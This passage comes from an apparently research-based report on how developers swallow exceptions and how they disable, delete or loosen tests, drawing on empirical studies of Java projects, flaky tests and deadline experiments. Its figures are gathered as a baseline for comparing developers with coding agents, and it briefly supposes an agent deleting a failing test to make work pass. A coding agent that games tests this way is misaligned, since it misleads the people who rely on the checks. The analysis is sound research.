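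The most common causes were mistakes inside a handler (74 bugs) and missing handlers (57). Generic handlers caused only three bugs, although a 2013 version of Tomcat had 280 handlers for `Throwable` and more than 520 for `Exception`. Empty handlers caused two, one in each project. In a survey by Ebert and colleagues, many developers said they had fixed bugs caused by empty handlers.

Developers had even used empty handlers as a remedy. Ebert and colleagues found ten bugs whose patches contained one, and there may be more, because not every report links to its patch. In Tomcat, one patch changed the single line `session.expire()`, which ends a user's session, to this:

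```java
try {
    session.expire();
} catch (Throwable t) {
    ;
}
```

Before the patch, an exception from `expire` would have passed up to the caller, where somebody might have noticed it. The handler now discards it, which may be the right choice if the rest of the program doesn't depend on how the session ended. The patch also suggests why the records contain so many more missing handlers than empty ones. Users report exceptions that escape because they can see them, and an empty handler stops those reports whether or not it solves the problem.

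The count of two is also low because Ebert and colleagues defined the category narrowly. One Eclipse bug they describe was in a handler that only logged the exception. The patch made it pass the exception, with an error message, to a routine that is given the user's window. The original handler wasn't empty, but Yuan and colleagues would have counted the error as ignored. Many of Tomcat's handlers for `Throwable` rethrow two serious kinds of error and discard everything else, with a comment marking this as deliberate. A search for empty blocks misses these too. The 2 in 220 and the 25% therefore measure different things, and the true share of swallowed errors among the 220 bugs is probably higher than 1%.

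### Whether bad handlers predict defects

A third approach is to check whether files with bad handlers later have more bugs. De Pádua and Shang, in *Studying the Relationship between Exception Handling Practices and Post-release Defects* (2018), did this for two Java projects, Hadoop and the database library Hibernate, and one C# project, the website manager Umbraco. For each file with exception-handling code, they recorded whether developers had fixed a defect in it that was reported after release.

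Large, complicated and often-edited files tend to have more bugs anyway, so De Pádua and Shang first built a statistical model that estimated each file's chance of a defect from properties like these. They then added measures of 17 antipatterns, the bad practices they had counted in their earlier work, and checked which measures improved the estimate. Four improved it in at least one project. The table shows how much the estimated chance of a defect rose when a measure was 10% above its average.

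| Antipattern | Project | Rise in estimated chance of a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Generic handler | Umbraco | 10.5% |
| Handler that only displays or logs | Umbraco | 2.9% |
| Handler that only displays or logs | Hibernate | 0.8% |
| Ignoring a request to stop a thread (a task running alongside others) | Hadoop | 1.4% |
| Logging an exception and throwing it again | Hadoop | 0.3% |

The other 13 did not. They include empty handlers, handlers that return `null`, handlers with only a "TODO" note, and generic handlers that shut the program down. Others include failing to catch every possible exception, replacing one exception with another, and nesting try blocks.

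Of the patterns behind Aspirator's rules, only handlers that just log the error predicted defects. They were the only antipattern to do so in two projects, and they also account for nearly all the ignored errors in the catastrophic failures. In Hadoop, log-only handlers had no significant effect, but in a separate statistical model, files that logged a larger share of their possible exceptions had more defects. Any comparison between human and model-written code should therefore count log-only handlers as well as empty ones.

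The negative results are weak evidence that the other patterns are harmless. When two measures rose and fell together, de Pádua and Shang kept only one, so some antipatterns may never have had a proper test. Others are too rare for a statistical model to reveal much about them. In their earlier study of 16 projects, they found only 12 handlers, out of nearly 12,000, that contained just a "TODO" or "FIXME" note.

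The positive results also need to be read with caution. In Umbraco, the number of generic handlers correlated so closely with the number and size of all handlers that the 10.5% may reflect the amount of error-handling code. Two of the smaller effects, for log-only handlers in Hibernate and for logging and rethrowing in Hadoop, only just passed the usual test for statistical significance, and with so many measures tried, one or two could have passed by chance. De Pádua and Shang do not claim that any of these patterns causes defects. Wilson (2021), reviewing the study, welcomed the short list as a help to busy code reviewers but wanted the work repeated on more projects and in Python.

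### Rare causes and severe effects

Swallowed errors can play a part in a large share of outages even if few of the handlers that swallow errors ever cause one. Suppose a system has 100 such handlers and eight outages over ten years, and two of the outages trace back to two of those handlers. Swallowing then plays a part in 25% of the outages, yet 98% of the handlers that swallow errors have never caused one. Anyone who studies the outages will conclude that swallowing is dangerous, even though nearly all of the 100 handlers have done no visible harm.

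Aspirator gave warnings for 193 of 13,081 handlers, or 1.5%, in the current versions of Cassandra, HBase, HDFS and MapReduce (scanned together with Hadoop YARN). The same rules matched a third of the catastrophic failures in those systems. The rules came from these failures, but even allowing for that, the flagged handlers seem to cause far more than their share of catastrophic failures. Researchers can't tell how much more dangerous they are than other handlers without knowing how often each kind handled an error correctly, and Yuan and colleagues point out that their data excludes correctly handled errors.

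The harm a swallowed error does also depends on the kind of software. In Eclipse, one programmer may lose a menu entry or some documentation and restart the editor, whereas in HBase, every user of the database may lose data.

Bug records also miss swallowed errors because the handler discards the original error. Suppose the shop uses the version of `save_order` that returns `None` after a database failure, and stores that value as the order's number. Three weeks later the customer asks for a refund, and the refund code crashes because it can't look up order number "None". The bug report will be about refunds, and a developer in a hurry adds a check for `None` to the refund code and closes the report, leaving the handler in `save_order` unchanged.

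Li, Lu and colleagues built a diagnostic tool for failures of this kind in large online services (*ExChain*, 2024). They give three reasons why such failures are hard to trace. One exception can lead to another indirectly, through a changed value. The code may handle the original exception without logging it. And the visible failure can come much later, in a different part of the program.

Each of the bug studies would probably overlook the refund case. Ebert and colleagues treated a crash caused by a missing `null` check as an ordinary bug, along with any report that lacked the information to identify its cause. They thought undetected bugs were the most likely reason for their low totals. Yuan and colleagues used reports that ended in a confirmed fix, which favours failures that leave good evidence. In 76% of their failures, the system had printed an explicit error message. This selection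 may be why nearly all the ignored errors they found had at least reached a log. De Pádua and Shang assigned each defect to the file that developers changed to fix it, so the refund file would count as defective and the file containing `save_order` would look clean.

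## How developers disable, delete and loosen tests

Weakened tests are easier to trace than swallowed errors. Researchers have used project histories to follow thousands of Java tests that developers disabled, and about four in ten were still disabled when the study period ended. The developers mostly had ordinary reasons, such as a bug they were working on or a test that failed at random, but they often left the test disabled even after they fixed the bug.

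Deletion looks more innocent, since most deleted tests had checked code that no longer existed. There is much less evidence on loosened tests. They still run and pass, so a search for missing or skipped tests doesn't find them.

### Four ways to switch off a test

In *How Disabled Tests Manifest in Test Maintainability Challenges?* (2021), Kim, Yang and colleagues searched 122,000 commits (recorded sets of changes to a project) for changes that disabled a test. The commits dated from January 2015 to January 2020 and came from 15 large, popular open-source Java systems. These included Cassandra, Hadoop and HBase, whose outages Yuan and colleagues had studied.

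Java test tools recognise a test by an annotation, a label such as `@Test` above the method. The researchers' program looked for four kinds of change, shown here on a test for the shop:

```java
// 1. Add @Ignore, which tells the test tool JUnit to skip the test
@Ignore
@Test
public void savesOrder() { ... }

// 2. Set "enabled" to false, which does the same in another tool, TestNG
@Test(enabled = false)
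public void savesOrder() { ... }

// 3. Delete @Test, so that the tool sees an ordinary method
public void savesOrder() { ... }

// 4. Turn the whole test into a comment
// @Test
// public void savesOrder() { ... }
```

JUnit still lists a test marked `@Ignore` as skipped, but after the third or fourth change the tool simply runs one test fewer.

The search found 3,111 changes of these kinds, 2,581 to single tests and 530 to whole classes of tests. In the same test code, developers renamed things or changed a parameter's type 2,615 times, so disabling a test is about as routine as renaming one. The 3,111 changes came from 949 commits, or about 1 commit in 130. That rate is more useful than the raw total for comparing developers with coding agents. Kim and colleagues measured the test suites in lines of code, so their figures don't show what share of all tests developers disable.

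The count is probably a little low. The newest versions of JUnit use a different label, `@Disabled` (described in JUnit's *Disabling Tests*), and the search rules the researchers list don't include it. The researchers also say they may have missed tests in the oldest JUnit style, which needs no label. When they checked 584 of the program's results by hand, 97% were correct.

### What became of the disabled tests

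Some tests were disabled and re-enabled more than once, so the researchers also followed each of the 3,017 disabled tests to its last known state.

| State at the end of the study | Tests | Share | Median time disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still disabled | 1,251 | 41% | 793 days |
| Re-enabled | 918 | 30% | 39 days |
| Deleted | 848 | 28% | 92 days |

Kim and colleagues describe these times as averages, so the medians may be across projects rather than individual tests. The 793 days is a minimum, because the study ended before anybody dealt with those tests. Even so, developers who restored a test usually did so within about two months, and a test that had been disabled for a year was unlikely to be restored.

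In 58% of the changes that re-enabled a test, developers restored the test unchanged. This suggests that the tests had correctly failed because of a problem in the product's code or its dependencies, or that they covered code that had not been written yet.

### Concealment and ordinary maintenance

Two of the researchers read the commit messages, code comments and bug reports for a random sample of 349 disabled tests to find out why developers had switched them off. They dropped nine that the program had picked up by mistake, and their published categories cover 327 of the remaining 340. The last column of the table shows how many of the tests developers later restored, where the paper reports it.

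| Reason for disabling | Tests | Restored |
|---|---|---|
| A bug that the developers were working on | 81 | 32 |
| A flaky test | 42 | 7 |
| A bug that nobody was going to fix | 7 | 0 |
| A slow test, or one the build tool could not run | 3 | – |
| A new or changed feature, not yet finished | 62 | 30 |
| A feature on its way out, or code being reorganised | 16 | – |
| A test that somebody has to run by hand | 38 | – |
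| A fault or a missing feature in outside software | 21 | 6 |
| An unwanted inherited test, or a duplicate | 16 | – |
| An obsolete test | 5 | – |
| A mistake | 4 | 4 |
| No reason given | 32 | 7 |

Kim and colleagues group the first four rows, which cover 133 tests or about 41% (the paper's text gives 131), under the heading "Hiding Test Failures". The heading is accurate in that each test was failing and then stopped showing a failure, but it sounds worse than most of the cases were. In 81 of them, the developers knew about the bug and meant to fix it, and some had opened a bug report as a reminder. Another 42 tests were flaky, so their failures were weak evidence of a problem with the latest change.

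Only seven tests, about 2% of the sample, clearly looked like concealment. In these cases, developers had given up on fixing a real failure and disabled the test that revealed it, and the researchers found no mention of the disabled test in any bug report or document. If all 32 unexplained cases were also concealment, the share would be 12%. The true share could be higher still, because the researchers relied on what developers wrote, and a developer hiding a failure could falsely describe the test as "temporarily disabled".

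Developers often leave tests disabled even after resolving the underlying issue. They restored only 32 of the 81 tests that were awaiting a bug fix. Of the 141 sampled tests that stayed off until the end of the study, 68% had an issue that developers had resolved, 22% had no record in the bug tracker, and 10% had an issue that was still open. In Hive, a data warehouse built on Hadoop, several tests were still off after the developers had closed the bug reports about them.

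So developers lose far more tests through neglect than through concealment, but the effect on the software is the same. If someone switches off `test_save_order` while fixing the delivery charge and never switches it back on, the next programmer to break the total gets no warning.

SonarSource, which makes tools that check code for bad practices, has a rule that flags any skipped test without a comment explaining why, because nobody may ever reactivate the test. Requiring a comment would help with the unexplained cases, but less with the 68% where an explanation existed and nobody acted on it.

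### Flaky tests as a reason to ignore a failure

Suppose the shop's database takes a moment to store an order, and a test checks for the order immediately after sending it. The test passes when the database is quick and fails when it is busy.

Eck, Palomba and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Flaky Tests*, asked 21 developers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, to explain 200 flaky tests that they had fixed. Nearly half of the tests were flaky because they did not wait for a result or because tasks running at the same time interfered with each other. Developers usually fixed these tests by making them wait, and disabled only about 1% of them. However, the sample included only flaky tests that developers had marked as fixed, so it leaves out those they ignored.

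Ignoring test failures can be rational. *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (Habchi, Haben and colleagues, 2021) cites figures from Google, where 84% of changes from pass to fail involved a flaky test. A developer there who blamed the test when it first failed would usually have been right. But a developer who blamed the test every time would also have dismissed the other 16% of failures, and even a flaky test can fail because of a real fault in the code.

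Most developers respond to a flaky test by running it again. *A Survey on How Test Flakiness Affects Developers* (Gruber and Fraser, 2022) asked 335 professionals how often they used various remedies, on a scale from 0 (never) to 4 (always). Rerunning the test scored 2.80, and disabling it scored 1.29, a little above "rarely". The developers also reported that they "sometimes" saw people rerun a failed test without looking into the failure (an average of 2.08). Among the 102 who worked with the car maker BMW, the average was 2.54. Nearly all of that group used automated builds, and 76% said flaky tests very often or always got in the way of merging a pull request.

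Rerunning a test until it passes can hide a fault as well as disabling the test can, but it changes no file, so a count of disabled tests based on commits will miss it. Suppose a bug makes one checkout in four fail, because two customers sometimes buy the last copy of a book at the same moment. If the build reruns a failed test up to two times and accepts any pass, it will block the change only when the test fails three times in a row, which has a probability of 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or about 1.6%. The other 98.4% of the time, the bug gets through and a quarter of customers' checkouts fail.

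Bugs like this are not rare among flaky tests. In the Mozilla sample, the fault was in the product's code in 34% of the cases where tasks interfered with each other. Habchi and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners and concluded that people sometimes blame a flaky test when a feature of the product is unreliable. In Gruber and Fraser's survey, a few respondents named failures in production as a consequence of flakiness. Others listed disabling tests as a harm, although the researchers had counted it as a remedy.

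A developer who disables a flaky test has a better excuse than one who disables a test that always fails, but may be discarding the only sign of a real bug. The harm is greater when the test stays disabled, and in the sample from Kim and colleagues, only 7 of the 42 flaky tests were re-enabled.

### Tests for features that don't exist yet

In test-driven development, programmers write the tests before the code. Every test fails at first because the code it checks doesn't exist yet. An automated build that requires every test to pass would therefore reject every contribution until the last feature was finished.

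Sarma, Jacobs and colleagues (2015), in *Unit testing, model validation, and biological simulation*, describe how OpenWorm, an attempt to simulate a whole roundworm, uses skipped tests. The project's database collects facts about the animal's anatomy from published research. Contributors often write the tests for a new set of facts before adding the facts, and skip those tests until the data is there. They then run the tests to check that the data is fit to use, and the number that pass also serves as a measure of progress.

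Besides skipping, many test tools let a programmer mark a test as an expected failure. This is how it looks in pytest, a common test tool for Python, if the shop has planned refunds but not written them:

```python
@pytest.mark.xfail(strict=True, reason="refunds are not written yet")
def test_refund():
    refund(order_id=7)
    assert database.find(7).refunded == 30
```

Unlike a skipped test, this one runs every time. While `refund` is missing, the test fails as expected and the build still passes. Once `refund` works correctly, the test passes, and `strict=True` makes pytest report the unexpected pass as a failure. The programmer has to remove the mark for the build to pass, and from then on the test works normally. A plain skip has no such reminder, and developers seem to need one. In the Java sample, they restored 30 of the 62 tests they had disabled because of an unfinished feature.

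Disabling a test that used to pass removes protection against bugs, while adding a new test that is already skipped does not. A count of skip labels includes both, so a fair comparison of human and agent pull requests has to check whether each skipped test had ever run.

### Deleted tests had mostly lost their subject

Deleting a test is the most drastic way to stop it from failing. In *Understanding Myths and Realities of Test-Suite Evolution*, Pinto, Sinha and Orso (2012) studied how often developers delete tests for this reason by comparing successive versions of six Java programs, 88 versions in all. Whenever a test was missing from the new version of a program, they ran the old test on that version to see what would have happened if the developers had kept it.

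| Result of the old test on the new version | Deleted tests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It no longer compiles | 1,482 | 58% |
| It runs and fails | 112 | 4% |
| It passes | 947 | 37% |

Over the same period the developers repaired 1,121 failing tests and deleted 1,594. Most of the deleted tests could not compile, typically because they called a method that was no longer in the program. Deleting a test makes sense when the feature it checks has been removed, so these figures don't show that developers were avoiding repairs.

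Any gaming should show up in the second row, where the feature still exists but its changed behavior fails the test. Pinto and colleagues examined a random 30 of these 112 tests and judged every one obsolete. One came from JFreeChart, a library for drawing charts, which used to treat any year before 1900 as invalid. The test checked that the year 1900 had no predecessor. The next version accepted earlier years, so the test would have failed, and deleting it was right. Finding no suspicious deletions in a sample of 30 is still compatible with a rate of up to about 10% among the 112, which would be about 11 out of all 2,541 deletions.

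Most of the removed tests that would have passed had only been moved to another file or renamed. This was true of all ten that the researchers looked at. Removing a test of this kind left coverage, the part of the program's code that the tests run, unchanged in 75% of cases.

This study compared official releases, so it missed any test that developers deleted and restored between two of them. Bhatta, Kendemah and Jha (2025), in *Understanding Test Deletion in Java Applications*, went through the same six programs commit by commit and confirmed each deletion by hand, which excluded tests that had only been moved or renamed. Developers deleted tests in about 1.5% of commits. Of the 7,326 deleted tests, 91.4% were obsolete, and most of these were deleted in the same commit as the code they checked. Another 7% passed and 1.6% failed. All the failing tests were placeholders that the developers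 of one program, the date library Joda-Time, had written to fail.

The study can't quite establish that nobody in the six projects deleted a test to get rid of a real failure, though its results suggest this. Bhatta and colleagues ran each test on the version just before its deletion. If a programmer at the shop accidentally dropped the delivery charge, saw `test_save_order` fail, and deleted the test in the same commit, the test would still pass on the previous version, which included the charge. The study would then have counted it among the passing tests, which it calls redundant.

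Any gaming of this kind would therefore be among the 518 passing tests. For 103 of them, deletion reduced coverage, so they were not fully redundant, and the commits added no tests to replace them. Of these, 101 came from PMD, a program that checks Java code for faults. The researchers could not say why PMD's developers had removed them. They reran the tests three times to see if flakiness was the reason, but found no flaky tests.

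The category of obsolete tests is also broad, because it includes any test that called a removed method, even if calling the replacement would have repaired it. Still, in both studies most deleted tests had nothing left to check, and only a small minority of deletions could be hiding a fault. An agent that deletes a failing test for a feature still in the product is doing something these developers rarely did, at least in the code they published.

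### Loosened tests

Neither group set out to count loosened tests. Kim and colleagues excluded tests in which a developer had commented out only an assertion. Pinto and colleagues recorded what developers changed when they repaired a broken test. Of the 1,121 repairs, 24% removed an assertion, 21% added one, and 5% changed the value an assertion expected. The figures for removed assertions and changed values are upper limits on how often repairs loosened tests in these ways, since a removed assertion may have been out of date or replaced by a better one. Pinto and colleagues also noticed developers removing assertions from tests that already passed, but they gave no figure.

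Changing an assertion to fit the program is common enough that researchers have automated it. Pinto and colleagues describe ReAssert, a 2009 tool by Daniel and colleagues that suggests repairs for broken Java tests. It can suggest replacing the expected value with whatever the program now produces, such as changing the expected total in the shop's test from 30 to 24. If a call in the test raises an exception, it can suggest putting the call inside a try block that catches that type of exception.

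The first suggestion saves some typing if the shop has made delivery free. If the programmer forgot the delivery charge, accepting the suggestion makes the test expect the bug, so the test will fail when somebody fixes the code.

The most defensible kind of loosening is to widen a tolerance, the difference that a test allows between the expected result and the actual one. Some tolerance is necessary because computers store most decimal fractions approximately. In Python, `0.1 + 0.2` gives 0.30000000000000004, so a test that demands exactly 0.3 fails although the code is correct. For an order total, a sensible assertion might be:

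```python
    assert abs(database.find(7).total - 30) < 0.001
```

The `< 0.001` check accepts any rounding error and still rejects 24. With `< 10`, it would also accept 24, since the missing delivery charge is only 6. A tolerance should be larger than the variation correct code produces and smaller than the error a fault would cause.

That rule is harder to follow in machine-learning code, because the results of correct code can vary a lot. Suppose the shop trains a model to recognise fraudulent orders. Training starts from random numbers, so each run ends with a different accuracy. In this example, correct code averages 92%, and the results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A bug that makes the training program skip part of its data lowers the average to 87%, with the same spread. If a test trains the model once and requires a minimum accuracy, its usefulness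 depends on where the programmer sets that minimum.

| Minimum accuracy | Test fails although the code is correct | Test fails when the bug is present |
|---|---|---|
| 91% | 15.9% of runs | more than 99.9% |
| 89% | 0.1% | 97.7% |
| 85% | almost never | 2.3% |

With the minimum at 91%, the test is flaky and fails about one run in six even when the code is correct. Lowering the minimum to 89% is a proper repair because it removes nearly all the false alarms and the test still catches the bug almost every time. Lowering it further to 85% gains almost nothing, since few false alarms remain, and makes the test useless against this bug. Yet the two edits look alike in the project's history, because each lowers one number by a few points and could carry the commit message "fix flaky test".

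A reviewer can check whether a loosened test still catches bugs by running the correct code many times to measure how much its results vary, then breaking the code on purpose to see if the test fails. If a bug lowers the average score only from 92% to 91%, results from the correct and broken code overlap so much that no minimum score can reliably separate them in a single run. The programmer can instead train the model 25 times and test the average, which varies only a fifth as much. With a minimum of 91.5%, the test then fails on correct code about 0.6% of the time and catches the bug about 99.4% of the time, but it takes 25 times as long to run.

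In the Mozilla sample, 40 tests were flaky because they accepted too narrow a range of results. Developers found and corrected the cause of the failed assertion in 45% of these cases. In 20% they adjusted the test's values or allowed a larger difference, and in 16% they disabled the test, perhaps, as Eck and colleagues suggest, because they lacked time to work out the right range. The developers rated this kind of flakiness among the easiest to fix, with an effort of 1 on a scale of 5. The study did not examine whether anyone had checked that the adjusted tests still caught faults, which takes more effort than changing a number.

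Developers also loosen time limits, which are a kind of tolerance. Eighteen of the Mozilla tests were flaky because they sometimes exceeded their time limit, and in 85% of these cases the developers raised it. That is correct if the test has grown or the build machine is slow. But if a change to the shop's code has made checkout take 20 seconds instead of 2, raising the limit from 10 seconds to 30 removes the only warning of the slowdown.

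## Why developers do it, and whether deadlines are the cause

Developers seldom record why they swallowed a particular error or left a test switched off, so researchers have mostly asked them about error handling and testing in general. Many work for organisations that set no rules for error handling. Beginners find exceptions difficult, and a lot of developers dislike testing. Developers also mention deadlines, but less often than people might expect.

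Studies that measured behavior under time pressure disagree. In one experiment, students in a hurry wrote tests similar to those of students with plenty of time. In another, the effect of impossible deadlines depended on how shortcuts were counted. Code quality fell before releases in four large projects but not in four others. No published study appears to have checked whether developers disable more tests shortly before a release, although the data needed to do so is public.

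### What developers say about exceptions

Besides reading bug reports, Ebert and colleagues surveyed developers of Eclipse and Tomcat and developers in Brazil. They sent more than 4,000 emails and received 154 replies, 58 from Eclipse and Tomcat developers and 96 from Brazil. Only 27% of respondents said that their organisation had policies or standards for error handling, and 70% said that it had no tests aimed at error-handling code. 61% said that documenting exceptions had little or no importance in the design phase.

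So in most of these organisations, a handler may run for the first time during a real failure. Still, about 40% of respondents rated the exception-handling code in their projects as good or very good, and 14% rated it as bad or very bad. While 44% said exception bugs were easy or very easy to fix, only 7% said the same of other bugs. They may be right, but developers have little basis for that confidence if they never test their handlers and the handlers hide the evidence when they go wrong.

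When asked why they used exception handling, 66% of respondents said they wanted the program to tolerate faults, and 43% said the language required it (they could choose several answers). Nearly all respondents had worked in Java, so the 43% fits Hejlsberg's complaint about checked exceptions. The questionnaire describes the conditions in which developers swallow errors, but it had no question about why anyone had left a handler empty, so the motive is a guess.

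Rules may not change developers' behavior much either. One respondent from the Eclipse and Tomcat group described a policy requiring a comment in a set format in any handler that ignores an exception. Ebert and colleagues looked at 12 empty handlers in Tomcat and found that 5 had no comment.

Shah, Görg and Harrold (2010) got closer to developers' motives by interviewing eight novices and seven experts in industry. The novices tended to ignore exceptions because they found handling them complex. Most of them said they used exception handling for debugging, or because the language required it. The experts called it a crucial part of development and used it mainly to give people understandable failure messages. They also confirmed that novices ignore exceptions.

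Students have the same difficulty. In *Students' Strategies for Exception Handling*, 56 students solved a programming problem that called for exceptions. Of these, 23 used no exception mechanism and 25 used one poorly, for example by relying only on the generic `Exception`. Just seven reached one of the two highest levels.

Inexperience is therefore a plausible cause, but it can't be the only one, since the most experienced developers in the GitHub data of Asaduzzaman and colleagues ranked highest for most of the bad practices. An expert can sincerely call error handling crucial in an interview and still leave a handler empty because the failure seems harmless or because their main task is something else. We can't estimate how often that happens from fifteen interviews.

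### Why developers test less than they could

There is more evidence on testing. Straubinger and Fraser (2023), in *A Survey on What Developers Think About Testing*, questioned 284 professionals whom they had recruited through a paid online panel. Of these, 42% wanted to spend more of their time on testing, about a third wanted to spend less, and about a quarter were content (one passage of the paper swaps the last two figures). Respondents explained their preference in their own words, and the researchers sorted the answers. These were the most common reasons for wanting to test less:

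| Reason | Answers |
|---|---|
| Prefers coding, or dislikes testing | 70 |
| No working test process or infrastructure | 30 |
| More important work to do, and deadlines to meet | 21 |
| Testing is boring, frustrating or repetitive | 19 |
| Lack of testing skills | 15 |
| Too few resources to test well | 13 |
| No proper training | 4 |

Dislike and boredom together account for half of the 178 answers. Deadlines share a row with "more important work", so they account for at most 21 answers, or 12%. Six other reasons had one answer each.

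That comparison may slightly understate the role of deadlines, because the table covers people who want to test less, and someone short of time may well want to test more. When asked whether their current project was tested well enough, respondents repeatedly cited a lack of time and resources among their complaints. Nearly 60% also said they would test more if others valued it more. One respondent described managers who took an interest in testing only after a serious bug had hurt the business, and lost interest once the crisis was over.

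Developers' own accounts of testing are also gloomier than what observers see them do. *How Developers Engineer Test Cases* (2021), an observational study, found that developers wrote tests for boundary cases and exceptions as well as for cases where everything works. It cites an earlier field study that followed 2,443 developers for two and a half years, in which the most typical response to a failing test was to read the test and the code it checks. Most failures presumably end in a repair this way, so they don't appear in a count of disabled tests.

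Swillus, Hoda and Zaidman (2026), in *On the emergence of testing strategies*, doubt that a list of general causes is possible. They interviewed 19 developers, most for about an hour, and built a theory from the transcripts instead of testing an existing one. They concluded that developers test when it seems valuable and they can do it efficiently, and that both conditions depend on the project. For example, complexity led some interviewees to write tests, because tests helped them keep an overview, but discouraged others, because nobody had built the tools to make testing such a system bearable.

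These conditions also reinforce themselves. A newcomer to a project with good tests can copy one and change a few lines, but if there are none, writing the first is a lot of work, so the newcomer skips it and the next newcomer faces the same problem. A team that considers its program untestable will spend an extra week on something else, which would explain why more time doesn't necessarily lead to more testing, as Swillus and colleagues report from the interviews.

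They also heard that orders to test can backfire. Some organisations require tests to run a certain percentage of the code, and developers who see no point in this may write useless tests to reach the number. In the online shop, such a test might look like this:

```python
def test_save_order():
    save_order(Order(id=7, items=[12, 12], delivery=6))
```

The test runs every line of `save_order` but checks nothing, so the coverage figure rises while the missing delivery charge goes undetected. Developers can game a target this way even without a deadline, because the target is easier to reach than the purpose behind it.

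Nineteen interviews can't establish how common any of this is, and Swillus and colleagues say they aren't seeking an objective truth about testing. Their theory is also hard to refute, since it allows almost any condition to either encourage or discourage testing. It is still a useful warning against expecting one answer to hold for all projects.

### Deadlines in developers' own accounts

In 2017 Testplant, a seller of automated testing tools, published a poll of 750 developers in the United States and Britain. According to ADTmag's *Release Pressure Forces 40% of Devs to Skip App Testing, Study Says*, 40% admitted to releasing untested apps, and 36% said they didn't get enough time to test properly before release. Testplant had a commercial interest in these results. Its chief executive concluded that companies urgently needed the kind of AI Testplant offered to close the gap.

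The poll's numbers also have problems. 62% of respondents said that most of the pressure came from consumers' expectations, and 60% said that most of it came from inside the company, so at least 22% agreed with two contradictory statements. The chief executive also said that 40% of *apps* were released untested, but the poll had counted *developers*. A developer who released one untested app and then tested the next thirty would be included in the 40%. The poll is reasonable evidence that many developers feel hurried, but poor evidence of how often they skip tests.

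Smaller studies by researchers without a product to sell also identify haste as a motive. *Technical debt* is programmers' name for shortcuts that save time now and create more work later. *Beyond the Code* (2020) asked developers why they had taken on debt that they had admitted in a project's issue tracker. In 12 of the 27 answers, developers said they did it to deliver faster. In nine, they said they hadn't known it was debt at the time, so they had made no deliberate trade, and in the remaining six, they gave other reasons. Haste was the most common motive but accounted for fewer than half of the cases.

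In *Testability First!* (2019), a case study of one team, the developers described about two years of constant pressure to add features. They knew the value of tests but wrote few of them. They also said that the requirements kept changing, which quickly made new tests obsolete, that many colleagues left, and that they gave up on testing any component that looked hard to test. They didn't usually write tests to reproduce reported bugs, either. With so many causes in one team, nobody can say how much testing the developers would have done if they'd had more time.

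### Time pressure in the laboratory

An experiment can separate these causes because the researcher decides who is in a hurry. Hurried developers might favor confirmatory tests, which check that the program works as described. For example, a test that orders two books is confirmatory, but one that orders minus one book or places an order while the database is down is not. A suite of only confirmatory tests never runs the error handlers.

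*Racing Against the Clock* (Edbert, Codabux and Verdecchia, 2025) summarises an experiment in which Salman and colleagues asked 42 graduate students to design tests, some under time pressure and some without it. Both groups leaned towards confirmatory tests, and time pressure didn't noticeably increase the tendency. An experiment with 42 people could have missed a modest effect, but the result suggests that people have a habit of testing only the expected case even without a deadline.

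In another experiment that Edbert and colleagues describe, Mäntylä and colleagues had 54 people write tests or review requirements. Those under time pressure worked more efficiently, and their results were no less effective. Both experiments used short, well-defined tasks, and neither gave participants a failing test and a reason to get rid of it.

A third experiment did give participants a way to cheat. In 2001 Robert Austin had argued from theory that managers could get better software by setting impossible deadlines more often. He reasoned that when such deadlines are rare, developers are tempted to take hidden shortcuts because reporting a delay makes them look bad beside colleagues who are on schedule. Admitting a delay would not be embarrassing if nearly everyone faced impossible deadlines.

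Basten, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of time pressure on software quality*, turned this into a game for pairs of students. Each student received eight points per round, worth money at the end. With a probability *p*, the student's deadline was unrealistic, and the student had to choose between reporting a delay and taking a shortcut to finish on time. The choice could cost points in three ways:

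- A student who reported a delay lost 4 points if the partner appeared to be on schedule.
- If one student took a shortcut, both lost 2 points, because bad software harms the whole company's reputation.
- If both took shortcuts, both lost 3 points.

Suppose that Ana has an unrealistic deadline and that her partner Ben always reports his delays. If Ana takes a shortcut, she loses 2 points. If she reports the delay, she loses 4 points only when Ben's deadline is realistic, so her expected loss is 4 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that a deadline is unrealistic. The two losses are equal at *p* = 0.5, so Ana does better to take the shortcut when *p* is lower than that and to report the delay when it is higher.

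But if Ben always takes shortcuts, he always appears to be on schedule. Ana then loses 4 + 2*p* points on average if she reports a delay and 2 + *p* if she takes a shortcut, so she loses fewer points with the shortcut whatever *p* is. When *p* is above 0.5, a pair can therefore settle into both being honest or both taking shortcuts. Austin predicted that they would choose honesty, which loses both of them fewer points.

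In the first experiment, 48 students played 48 rounds, choosing between abstract options. In the second, 124 students played 11 rounds and had to build small web pages. The table gives the share of unrealistic deadlines that ended in a shortcut, which Basten and colleagues report, and the share of all deadlines that ended in one, calculated from their counts.

| Experiment | Chance of an unrealistic deadline | Shortcuts per unrealistic deadline | Shortcuts per deadline of any kind |
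|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract choices | 40% | 75% | 30% |
| | 60% | 42% | 25% |
| | 75% | 44% | 33% |
| | 90% | 21% | 19% |
| Web pages | 40% | 58% | 26% |
| | 50% | 45% | 24% |
| | 70% | 37% | 27% |
| | 90% | 40% | 36% |

The third column supports at least the direction of Austin's prediction. In the first experiment, the odds that a student reported the delay were 11.3 times as high when the chance of an unrealistic deadline was 90% as when it was 40%. In the second, they were 2.1 times as high. Shortcuts became less common when the chance was above 50%, though Austin's model had predicted that they would disappear.

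A customer would care about the last column, the share of all deadlines that ended in a shortcut. In the web-page experiment, that share rose from 26% to 36% when students had a 90% chance of an unrealistic deadline, because they were more honest about each unrealistic deadline but faced twice as many. A manager who had followed Austin's advice there would have had more candid developers but worse software. Basten and colleagues conclude that more frequent unrealistic deadlines go with higher quality, but in their second experiment this is true only if we ignore the realistic deadlines.

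The evidence is weaker than the odds ratios suggest, because the analysis treats each decision as independent although every student made many. When the researchers compared pairs of students instead, the trend in the web-page experiment was no longer significant. In the abstract game, the trend persisted mainly in the second half, after the students had changed partners.

The game also can't show whether deadlines cause shortcuts, because that link was built into its rules. A student with a realistic deadline automatically delivered good work. The experiment does show that people under the same deadline behave differently depending on the consequences of admitting a delay. That fits the complaints about recognition in the survey by Straubinger and Fraser. Basten and colleagues point out that this effect may matter less in teams whose members talk every day and know each other's schedules.

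### Code quality before a release

Edbert and colleagues looked for the effect of deadlines in real code. They analysed about 12,300 daily snapshots of eight open-source projects that publish releases on a regular schedule, with 371 releases between them. To measure technical debt, they used SonarSource's tool SonarQube, which estimated how many minutes it would take to fix all the "code smells" (signs of poor design or style) in each snapshot.

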